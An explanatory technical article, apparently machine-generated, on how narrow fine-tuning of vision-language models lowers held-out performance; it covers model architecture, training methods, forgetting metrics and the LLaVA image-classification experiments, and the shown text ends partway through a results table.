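# How fine-tuning a vision-language model on narrow data can lower its performance on other tasks

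## What fine-tuning changes in a vision-language model

In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught a vision-language model to count the objects in photographs. When they then asked the model for a caption, it produced "There are 2 photos in the photo."

A vision-language model (VLM), also called a multimodal large language model (MLLM) or a large multimodal model (LMM), is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Training one from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so people who need a special skill usually fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples. The base model is the model just before fine-tuning, and the target task is the one the new examples teach. A held-out task is one that the examples leave out and that researchers use to check what else has changed. Fine-tuning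 usually raises scores on the target task but often lowers scores on held-out tasks, sometimes by a few percentage points and sometimes by far more. Researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether the model lost an ability or started answering in the wrong form.

### From image to answer

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a projector maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, and the language model, called the language backbone, writes the answer.

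The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) gives the sizes for one widely used model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the encoder cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a vector of 1,280 numbers for each. The projector joins the vectors of four neighbouring squares and maps them to a single vector of 3,584 numbers, the width the backbone uses for a token (a word or piece of a word). A 448-by-448-pixel image therefore becomes 1,024 squares and then 256 vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), a study of how VLMs use images, describes these vectors as entering the backbone's context like the embedding (the vector) of any other token. The backbone then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

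The backbone alone produces the words, so the model can answer only "2" even if the encoder accurately represents two dogs on a beach.

Newer models keep the same three parts, with some changes. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that also adds features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the backbone. Its successor, Qwen3.5, replaces ordinary attention in three of every four layers with a form that needs less compute, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Zhu and colleagues studied older backbones that use ordinary attention in every layer, so their findings about attention weights may not fully apply to models like Qwen3.5.

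### Inside one transformer block

The backbone is a stack of blocks with the same design, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Every position in the context, whether it holds a word or a piece of the image, has a running vector called the residual stream, and each block adds two things to it:

$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}$$

Here $r^{(l)}$ is the stream after block $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is the attention output, and $f^{(l)}$ is the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP.

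Attention moves information between positions. From its input $x$ it computes queries $Q = xW_Q$, keys $K = xW_K$ and values $V = xW_V$, and returns

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V\,W_O$$

where $d_k$ is the width of a key. The match between a query and a key decides how much one position draws from another, the values are what it draws, and $W_O$ writes the mixture back into the stream. If the question is about the colour of a car, this is the step that brings in the image vectors showing the car.

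The MLP works on each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \left(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\right)W_{\text{down}}$$

The gate and up matrices each expand the vector, from 3,584 to 18,944 numbers in the Qwen example. The function $\phi$ suppresses most negative values, and $\odot$ multiplies the two results entry by entry. Each of the 18,944 entries acts roughly as a detector for some feature of the context. The down matrix converts the active detectors back into a vector of the original width, which the block adds to the stream. After the last block, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Since the final stream includes the sum of all the blocks' outputs, a change to the down matrix can directly shift next-token probabilities.

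The evidence for this picture of the MLP comes largely from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). They took 160 detectors from a 16-layer text model, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every detector, such as passages ending in a time range. Geva and colleagues then checked whether the vector that a detector writes favours the token that actually came next in its top passage. In the upper layers it did so up to 3.5% of the time, against 0.0004% for a random guess. In at least 68% of cases, though, a layer's combined output favoured a token that none of its individual detectors favoured. "Detect, then write" is therefore a fair first description of a block's MLP, but a single detector rarely determines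 the prediction. $W_O$ also writes to the stream.

### What the training loss leaves out

Most of the fine-tuning in this field is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers token by token. When the examples are pairs of instruction and answer, the usual name is instruction tuning, and most base models have already been through a round of it. For an image $I$, an instruction $q$ and a correct answer $y$, SFT minimises the next-token cross-entropy

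$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(I,q,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I, q)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trainable weights and $D$ for the fine-tuning set. Suppose the right answer is "4" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.1. The loss is then about 2.3. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1.

The loss is averaged only over the examples in $D$. Two sets of weights that give identical probabilities on the counting examples therefore have the same loss, even if one still writes good captions and the other answers every request with a number, and the gradient does not steer training towards the better one. The only protection is that training starts from the base model's weights and may not move far from them. If every answer in $D$ is a number, every example raises the probability of numbers as a group, and no example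 lowers it where a number would be wrong.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a 2-million-parameter text model on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after another. Each time, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When they added examples of the earlier tasks that the model itself had generated, the forgetting disappeared. But small models that had already trained on a very large amount of text had little spare capacity, and improving on new data still lowered their performance on old data. The Qwen Team mixed text-only data into Qwen3-VL's training to preserve its language ability, but people who fine-tune the finished model on a few thousand X-rays usually don't add such data.

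### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory, freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d or $k$. (In practice, $BA$ is also multiplied by a constant.) $B$ starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the base model. One MLP matrix in Qwen2.5-VL-7B measures 3,584 by 18,944 and holds 67,895,296 weights. At rank 16, LoRA instead trains 16 × (3,584 + 18,944) = 360,448 numbers, or 0.53% as many.

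LoRA can cause substantial forgetting even though it leaves the original weights unchanged, because the model adds $BA$ to them for every input, captions included. Only removing the addition restores the base model. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more when they trained a 205-million-parameter text model on mathematics. They used a single learning rate for all methods, which probably put LoRA at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. It also found that LoRA learns better when applied to the MLP matrices than to attention alone, which places the trainable additions in the layers that produce the model's output preferences.

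The learning rate controls the size of each update. Roughly, training subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the weights. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, it is usually the most important setting. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English and then on Spanish, always to the same Spanish loss, and found that lower rates in the Spanish phase preserved more English. Halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed, and below a certain rate, slower training brought no further benefit.

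In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers instead of being given them, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a common variant, compares several answers to the same question. RL differs from SFT in two ways that matter for forgetting. First, the model trains on text it wrote itself, called on-policy data, so RL seldom pushes it toward wording it found very improbable. Second, each answer supplies little information. Thinking Machines estimate that an SFT example supplies information in proportion to its number of tokens, while an RL answer supplies about one bit, for whether it is right or wrong. By that estimate, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems supply about 320,000 bits. These differences don't guarantee that RL leaves other skills alone, because the reward doesn't measure performance on tasks outside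 the training set either.

### Narrow data and small data

People often confuse narrow data, which has little variety in its tasks or answer forms, with small data, which has few examples. A dataset of a thousand examples spread over captions, charts, geometry and street signs would be small but not narrow.

Fine-tuning on plenty of data can also lower performance on other tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained text-only models on five tasks in turn, including text simplification and headline writing, with 100,000 samples and three epochs. BLOOMZ-7.1B's average score on six reasoning tests fell from 59.2% to 49.2%. Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier, broad instruction tuning protects a model, but their results are mixed. LLaMA-7B lost 18.4 points and its instruction-tuned version, Alpaca, lost 6.4, whereas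 BLOOM lost 5.0 and the instruction-tuned BLOOMZ lost 9.9.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on invented biographies and then on new people, varying only where the new answers lay in the vocabulary. When the new answers were spread over the whole vocabulary, recall of the old facts declined slowly. When they came from one part of it, recall of old facts with answers elsewhere collapsed almost at once, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined. Recalling facts in a text model is very different from visual reasoning, but the result suggests that uniform answers in the fine-tuning data may matter more than a uniform subject.

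Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also cause overfitting. Training usually repeats the examples for many epochs, and 1,000 examples seen twenty times produce as many updates as 20,000 seen once. The model first learns what the examples have in common. Later it can reduce the training loss further only by memorising individual pairs of image and answer, and its accuracy on new examples of the same task stops improving or drops. Unlike forgetting, which harms other tasks, overfitting harms the target task, but the extra passes can worsen both because they keep changing the weights. The usual remedy is to stop training when the loss on unseen examples no longer falls.

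### Catastrophic forgetting, and two ways to read it

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in earlier abilities caused by training on something new. The idea goes back to McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts their experiment. A small network learned the 17 sums of single digits that involve a one perfectly, then learned the 17 that involve a two. Its accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, 1% after ten, and zero after 15. People, by contrast, forget a first list of word pairs gradually when they learn a second. French traces the network's sudden loss to the shared weights that also let it generalise. All the sums use the same weights, so changing the weights for one sum affects the others.

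Even then, there was doubt that a score of zero meant a network had lost everything it had learned about a task. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost, and found that relearning was often very quick. Later researchers found cases where the loss was more severe.

It is also unclear whether a VLM that scores lower on other tasks after fine-tuning has lost the ability to do them. Fine-tuning may have overwritten the weights that held the ability, in which case only proper retraining will restore it. Alternatively, the model may have developed a response bias, a tendency to give the kind of answer found in the fine-tuning set, which lowers its scores on other tasks even where it can still do them.

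In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that stops answering correctly has lost the knowledge or only the ability to produce it. They trained a text model on facts about 100,000 invented people, then on questions about them, and then on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100%, and 96% when they did this at the end of the new training. The retraining did not include the tested facts, so the model's weights must still have contained them. If anything, these figures understate the recovery, because the 10% required only a correct first token, while the 96% required an exact match.

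That shows the knowledge is hidden but doesn't yet explain why. In Palit and colleagues' model, the cause looks a lot like response bias. Early training pushed the internal vectors of all the old facts in one common direction, towards the new answers, and subtracting that shift removed the collapse. The later, slow decline came from changes to individual facts and was real loss. A single training run can therefore both hide knowledge and erase it, in proportions that depend on the data and on when the model is tested. It is harder to know whether skills such as reading a chart or working through a geometry problem behave like stored facts, because a skill has no single entry to look up.

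### The benchmarks

A few public tests recur across the experiments. The answer format each one expects matters as much as its subject, because a model with a response bias can fail just by answering in the wrong format. GSM8K contains no images, so a change to the vision encoder cannot affect its scores, and any loss must come from the backbone.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
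| MMMU | University-level questions in many subjects, with images | Mostly multiple choice |
| MathVista | Mathematics based on charts, diagrams and photographs | Multiple choice or a short answer |
| MMStar | Varied questions selected because they need the image | Multiple choice |
| ScienceQA | School science questions, some with an image | Multiple choice |
| AI2D | Questions about school science diagrams | Multiple choice |
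| POPE | Whether a named object is in the picture | Yes or no |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems, text only | A number, usually after written working |

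## How a loss on other tasks is measured

The simplest measure is the difference in accuracy between the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same held-out benchmarks. If there are several benchmarks, researchers usually average the differences, which can hide a large loss on one benchmark when the others show small gains.

In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL with reinforcement learning on one subject at a time (navigation, medical textbooks or puzzles) and tested it on ten general benchmark scores. In the worst case, a 2-billion-parameter model reached 99.8% on the medical questions but lost 67% of its score on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects. Science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs, so the average benchmark score stayed nearly flat. With supervised fine-tuning on the same medical data, the largest drop on any benchmark was 78.8%.

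Those are relative changes. In another of their runs, the score on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, fell from 64.4 to 3.8, a loss of 60.6 percentage points, or 94% of the starting score. A fall from 4% to 2% would be a loss of only two points but half the starting score, so a relative figure means little without the starting score.

Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a "worst-k curve". If $\Delta_b$ is the relative change on benchmark $b$, then

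$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in B_k}\Delta_b$$

where $B_k$ contains the $k$ benchmarks that fell most. At $k=1$ this is the single worst result, and at $k=10$ it is the ordinary average. The curve does have a bias of its own, because it selects the worst benchmark after the results are in. If training changed nothing and all ten differences were independent noise of equal size, the lowest would still lie about 1.5 standard deviations below zero on average. A drop of 67% is far too large to explain that way, but a drop of 3% might not be.

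### Several tasks in turn

Some experiments teach a model a series of tasks and test it on all the earlier ones after each stage. Let $A_{j,i}$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $j$, and $T$ the number of tasks. Backward transfer (BWT) averages the change on each task from the moment the model has just learned it to the end of the series:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(A_{T,i} - A_{i,i}\right)$$

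Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CoIN*, a benchmark for this kind of training, also use mean average accuracy (MAA). It takes the average score on all tasks learned so far, after every stage, and then averages those averages:

$$\text{MAA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{j}\sum_{i=1}^{j}A_{j,i}\right)$$

Here is an invented example with three tasks, in per cent:

| | Charts | Street signs | Counting |
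|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 55 | 40 | 30 |
| After charts | 80 | | |
| After street signs | 60 | 70 | |
| After counting | 50 | 65 | 90 |

BWT is [(50 − 80) + (65 − 70) + (90 − 90)] / 3 = −11.7 points. The last task always contributes zero, so many researchers divide by $T-1$ instead, which gives −17.5 here. MAA is the mean of the averages after the three stages, (80 + 65 + 68.3) / 3 = 71.1.

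Neither formula uses the first row, which holds the base model's scores. The fine-tuned model scores 5 points lower than the base model on charts and 25 points higher on street signs, so the overall change is much less severe than you would expect from a BWT of −11.7.

The same thing happens in CoIN. Chen and colleagues used LoRA to train LLaVA, an early open VLM, on eight tasks in sequence: school science, text in images, ImageNet object names, visual reasoning, photographs taken by blind people, locating a described object (grounding), general questions and book covers. BWT was −32.62 points. ImageNet accuracy fell from 96.05% just after training on it to 10.25% at the end of the sequence. But LLaVA had scored 0.33% on ImageNet before any of this training, and it finished above its starting score on six of the seven tasks before the last.

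Backward transfer (BWT) also favours a model that learns little. When Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA on a tenth of the data, its BWT improved to −16.17. This was partly because LLaVA reached only 3.73% on grounding, compared with 31.27% when trained on all the data, so it could lose at most 3.73 points on that task.

### Questions lost and questions gained

Even the score on one benchmark is an average over questions. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that averaging is a mistake for knowledge, since remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They measure losses and gains separately. Forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it. Their backward transfer, which differs from BWT above, is the share that went from wrong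 to right.

Suppose a base model answers 700 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly. After fine-tuning, it gets 90 of those wrong but answers 60 others correctly. Accuracy falls by 3 points, from 70% to 67%, although the newly wrong answers make up 9% of the test.

Some of the 90 may have been lucky guesses that later went wrong. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there should be one lucky one, so at accuracy $a$ the share of lucky answers is $(1-a)/(k-1)$. A loss by chance needs a lucky answer before training and a wrong one afterwards:

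$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

They subtract this from $F$ and replace any negative result with zero. With four options, the invented test has $F_{\text{chance}}$ = (0.30 / 3) × 0.33 = 3.3%, which leaves a corrected loss of 5.7%. The formula for chance gains has the same value, so the corrected gain is 2.7% and the net change is still −3 points. (Harmon and colleagues illustrate the correction with a fall from 80% to 70% and state a corrected loss of "about 6%", but their formula gives 8%.)

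In tests of nearly 30 combinations of text-only model and training, instruction tuning of base models caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge. It also substantially improved performance in mathematics.

The correction assumes that guesses are uniform and independent. A model that always picks "A" on questions it can't solve will repeat its correct guesses after training, and the formula then subtracts too much. The bigger problem is that answers can change without any training. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest in which Anthropic's Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It caught 9 flaws the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 items. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so their counts must include such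 changes. A model that solves a question 70% of the time has a 21% chance of getting it right in one run and wrong in the next.

Running the base model twice on the same questions shows how many answers to expect to change from sampling alone. Sampling many answers to each question reduces the effect of this randomness but takes more compute. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) does this to track the estimated success rate on individual prompts during training.

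Counting changed questions also gives a better significance test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that people who publish benchmark results often highlight the best score without testing whether the difference could be chance. For two models on the same questions, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which ignores every question on which both were right or both wrong. If training had no effect, losses and gains should be about equally common among the rest. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains,

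$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{90-60}{\sqrt{150}} \approx 2.45$$

Some papers use slightly different versions of this test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts one from the difference as a continuity correction, which would lower $z$ here to 2.37. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), on a Yiddish language model, uses the exact probabilities for $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. In all three versions, the probability of a split at least this uneven is between 1% and 2%. An unpaired comparison of 70% with 67% gives a $z$ of only about 1.4, because it ignores that both models answered the same questions.

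The 95% interval for the invented loss runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points. It accounts for chance in which questions were in the test, but not for how much the loss would vary between training runs. Most experiments have only one run because training is expensive. Kumar and colleagues repeated one of their nine combinations of subject and model size with three random seeds, and their conclusions held.

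### Predicting the loss from KL divergence

All of these measures miss any ability that nobody tested. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for something that predicts forgetting from the new task alone. Their best candidate was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

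Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ is the fine-tuned one. The divergence is zero when both give every answer the same probability, but it can be above zero even when both models have perfect accuracy. Suppose the base model splits its probability evenly between "4" and "four", both correct. If fine-tuning changes the split to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. At 99% and 1%, it is 1.61.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which a small network learned to classify pictures of clothes and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an even image, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. They trained it with RL and with SFT on different sets of correct labels, about 500 runs for each method. When they plotted forgetting of the clothes task against KL, the results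 followed a single curve, and a quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96. For the size of the weight change, $R^2$ was between 0.34 and 0.58, depending on how they measured the change.

They then computed which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and ran SFT on those. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with RL. This is better evidence than the correlation, because they changed the divergence deliberately and forgetting changed with it.

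The fit was weaker for a 3-billion-parameter text model, with an $R^2$ of 0.71, and later results are mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across several text models and tasks. RL had both low divergence and little forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict, but KL was much worse at ranking different kinds of SFT by how much forgetting they caused. One Llama model had a divergence of 39.3 and lost 34.6% on other tasks when trained on its own earlier answers. When trained on another model's answers, it had a higher divergence of 48.4 but lost only 28.9%.

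In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained text models on new documents and found correlations from −0.55 to +0.54. Each correlation is based on only six points, so its absolute value would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. These results are too noisy to be strong evidence either way.

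*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports an RL model that forgot less than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. But the study used a single base model and measured KL on the held-out tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' claim concerns KL on the new task.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the divergence on inputs from an old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. Keeping the divergence small on new inputs gives the same protection only if they resemble the old ones. None of the correlations above comes from a VLM answering questions about images, so for such models KL is at most an early sign of a loss, and measuring the loss still requires running the held-out tasks.

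### How scoring changes the result

A score also depends on how answers are graded. On ScienceQA, CoIN prompts the model for the letter of the correct option. After its last stage of training, LLaVA was shown a map of a colony and answered "New Hampshire". This was the right colony, but exact matching marked the answer wrong because the expected answer was "B".

Chen and colleagues therefore scored every task twice. What they call truth alignment compares the answer with the reference in the required form. For "reasoning capability", a text model, Qwen1.5-32B, acts as a judge and grades the content from 0 to 10, ignoring the form. These are LLaVA's results on the seven earlier tasks, with the judge's grades on a scale of 100:

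| Task | Exact: base | Exact: just trained | Exact: end | Judge: base | Judge: just trained | Judge: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 49.91 | 82.45 | 21.26 | 93 | 92 | 82 |
| TextVQA | 2.88 | 49.99 | 28.74 | 83 | 75 | 74 |
| ImageNet | 0.33 | 96.05 | 10.25 | 69 | 97 | 55 |
| GQA | 2.08 | 56.40 | 36.78 | 64 | 72 | 56 |
| VizWiz | 0.90 | 55.45 | 32.45 | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| Grounding | 0.00 | 31.27 | 0.83 | 35 | 58 | 52 |
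| VQAv2 | 0.68 | 62.20 | 42.50 | 64 | 75 | 58 |

With the judge's grades, LLaVA's BWT rises from −32.62 to −10.88, and that of a second model, Qwen-VL, rises from −16.94 to −3.25. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models mainly stopped following the instruction and kept most of the knowledge. This explanation is convincing for ScienceQA but only partial for ImageNet, where the judge's grade also fell, by 42 points.

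The choice of scorer reverses the comparison with the base model. LLaVA ended above its starting score on six of these seven tasks when scored by exact matching, but below it on six when scored by the judge. Most of what LLaVA appeared to learn from the series was therefore the short answer form, and it lost some content.

The judge also has faults. It gave 8 out of 10 for "Car" when the reference was "Pickup", and such leniency can hide a real loss of detail. Chen and colleagues checked it against GPT-4 and AI researchers, whose overall figures were similar (−11.50 and −8.13). The graders disagreed more on single tasks. On VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people, Qwen's grades showed a gain of 5 points, GPT-4's a loss of 17 and the researchers' a loss of 4. On grounding, a third model, MiniGPT-v2, scored 0.00 throughout by exact matching but above 90 from the judge. Either the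 exact scorer couldn't read the format of the model's boxes, or a judge working from text can't assess whether a box is accurate.

A simple check, which needs no judge, is to compare the model's score with what random guessing would get. On a balanced four-option test, guessing scores about 25%, and so does choosing "A" every time. With 1,000 questions, a guesser will rarely score more than 3 points above or below that. A model that scores 10% must be either systematically avoiding the correct options, which would take knowledge, or giving answers that the scorer doesn't recognise. The second is much more likely. LLaVA's 21.26% on ScienceQA is an example of a score below chance, because many of those questions have only two or three options and guessing would score about 40%. A score at chance level is harder to interpret, since it could come from guessing or from unrecognised answers.

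Another approach is to take the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Rojas Nunez and colleagues score their science questions this way. The model then cannot fail by answering in the wrong form, which helps show whether the ability survives. However, the score may be high even when the text a user would receive is useless.

Scores can also be harder to interpret when the prompt asks for written reasoning. If fine-tuning on bare answers has taught a model to skip the working, the base model may benefit from such a prompt while the fine-tuned model does not. The fine-tuned model does score lower, but this could be because it skips steps rather than because it has lost knowledge. Long reasoning can also run into the token limit, and the scorer then marks the unfinished answer wrong. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code reasoning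 wrote the number itself when the options were numbers, or put the answer inside Python code, so the amount of apparent forgetting depended heavily on how the software extracted answers.

Not every large drop comes from answers in the wrong form. Kumar and colleagues read the answers behind their 67% loss and found that the reasoning was still fluent and correctly laid out but no longer matched the picture. The model counted objects that weren't there, took shortcuts, or stopped checking its count.

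### What a before-and-after test should report

- The base model's own scores, from the same software, prompts, sampling settings and token limit. Published starting scores for Qwen3-VL-2B differ from one paper to another, so a borrowed baseline can create or cancel a loss.
- Every benchmark separately, in percentage points, with the number of questions.
- How many questions the model lost and gained, a paired significance test, and the number that change when the base model simply runs again.
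- The chance level, and the share of answers that the scorer could not read.
- A second way of scoring that ignores form, with a sample of its verdicts checked by people.
- Scores with and without written reasoning, for both models.
- The gain on the target task and the number of training runs, since a model that has learned nothing will usually have forgotten nothing either.

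## The first tests: LLaVA trained on small image-classification sets

Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the first well-known tests of forgetting in VLMs, reported in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They chose image classification partly because the vision encoder inside a VLM can usually classify images by itself, so the full model can be compared with it.

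The first tests used four public datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of object, and miniImageNet has 60,000 photographs in 100 classes, including several breeds of dog.

The evaluation method, EMT (Evaluating MulTimodality), has two steps. First, the VLM receives an image and a prompt to identify the object using one label from a list. GPT-3.5 then receives the correct label and the VLM's answer, and judges whether the answer is right with a yes or no. EMT needs this judge because VLMs often answer in a sentence instead of giving only the label.

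### Four models against their own encoders

Zhai and colleagues first tested four existing VLMs without training them further: LLaVA, Otter, InstructBLIP and LENS. These are the accuracies in per cent, with each encoder above the models that use it:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Encoder ViT-L-14** | 77.4 | 95.4 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| LLaVA-7B | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
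| LLaVA-13B | 53.8 | 67.7 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| Otter | 49.6 | 78.1 | 57.6 | 14.9 |
| **Encoder ViT-g-14** | 63.7 | 89.7 | 78.9 | 83.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 45.1 | 95.0 | 17.0 | 12.8 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 37.5 | 88.7 | 17.7 | 14.8 |
| **Encoder ViT-H-14** | 73.8 | 88.2 | 85.1 | 85.8 |
| LENS | 22.8 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 7.1 |

Only InstructBLIP-7B on CIFAR-10 beat its encoder. The other gaps are weak evidence of catastrophic forgetting, though Zhai and colleagues describe them that way. To classify an image, an encoder of this type compares the image's vector with a vector for each label and picks the closest, so it always returns a valid label. A VLM has to write the label, and it can fail at that without having forgotten anything. InstructBLIP described an aquarium fish as a fish in a tank, and LENS answered one CIFAR-10 question by listing most of the labels. LENS had the lowest scores of all, but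 fine-tuning can't have made it forget anything, because it connects existing vision modules to a language model whose weights stay frozen.

### Training LLaVA on one dataset at a time

The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because it compares versions of the same model. Zhai and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-13B on each of the four datasets for up to three epochs. In some runs they trained only the projector, a single matrix in this version of LLaVA. In the others they also trained the language backbone with LoRA. They kept the vision encoder frozen in every run.

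The training data was narrow but not small. Each dataset has tens of thousands of images, but the answers followed a fixed pattern, such as "The object is a(n) airplane." Here are the results for LLaVA-7B, again in per cent:

| Trained on | Weights trained | Epochs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (base model) | | | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| MNIST | Projector | 1 | 97.2 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 5.9 |
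| MNIST | Projector | 3 | 98.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projector | 1 | 20.5 | 90.5 | 47.3 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projector | 3 | 17.1 | 92.2 | 36.2 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Projector | 1 | 26.2 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 33.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Projector | 3 | 17.9 | 31.5 | 83.9 | 22.6 |
| miniImageNet | Projector | 1 | 0.7 | 49.5 | 38.1 | 68.7 |
| miniImageNet | Projector | 3 | 6.4 | 39.0 | 25.0 | 77.7 |
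| MNIST | LoRA + projector | 3 | 99.7 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LoRA + projector | 3 | 2.8 | 94.6 | 3.1 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LoRA + projector | 3 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 92.2 | 14.1 |
| miniImageNet | LoRA + projector | 3 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 95.3 |

Training the projector for one epoch on one of the three colour-photograph sets usually raised LLaVA's scores on the other two. CIFAR-10 training, for example, raised the miniImageNet score from 14.1% to 34.9%. The only drop came from miniImageNet training, which lowered the CIFAR-10 score by about 7 points. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a little training improves the match between visual and text features. By the third epoch, all six of these scores were lower than after the first, although three were still above the base model's.

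LoRA lowered performance on other datasets far more, and sooner, than training the projector alone. After a single epoch on CIFAR-100, the LoRA model scored 3.3% on CIFAR-10. LoRA also learned the target task better, which complicates the comparison. On miniImageNet, it reached 95.3%, compared with 77.7% for the projector alone. The larger model, LLaVA-13B, mostly followed the same pattern, with some exceptions. For example, three epochs of projector training on CIFAR-10 raised its MNIST score from 53.8% to 65.0%.

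Zhai and colleagues read the answers and found that the models used labels from their training sets regardless of the prompt. The LoRA model trained on MNIST answered a picture of an airplane with "The airplane is 8." Models trained on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet called an airplane a butterfly and an aircraft carrier, respectively.

The training format made this very likely. The training question was what the object in the image was, and the test prompt began with the same question, then added a list of allowed labels. A model trained on miniImageNet had therefore answered that question thousands of times with a miniImageNet label, and never with a list to choose from. The test largely measured whether adding the list could override this habit.

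### The same answers, scored another way

In an appendix, Zhai and colleagues rescored the answers without GPT-3.5, which changed the results considerably. They used the text half of CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same vector space, to turn each answer into a vector, and counted the label with the nearest vector as the prediction. This method counts "The airplane is 8." as "airplane", whereas GPT-3.5 marks it wrong.

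These are the before-and-after accuracies of LLaVA-7B with projector training:

| Trained on | Tested on | Judged by GPT-3.5 | Nearest label by CLIP |
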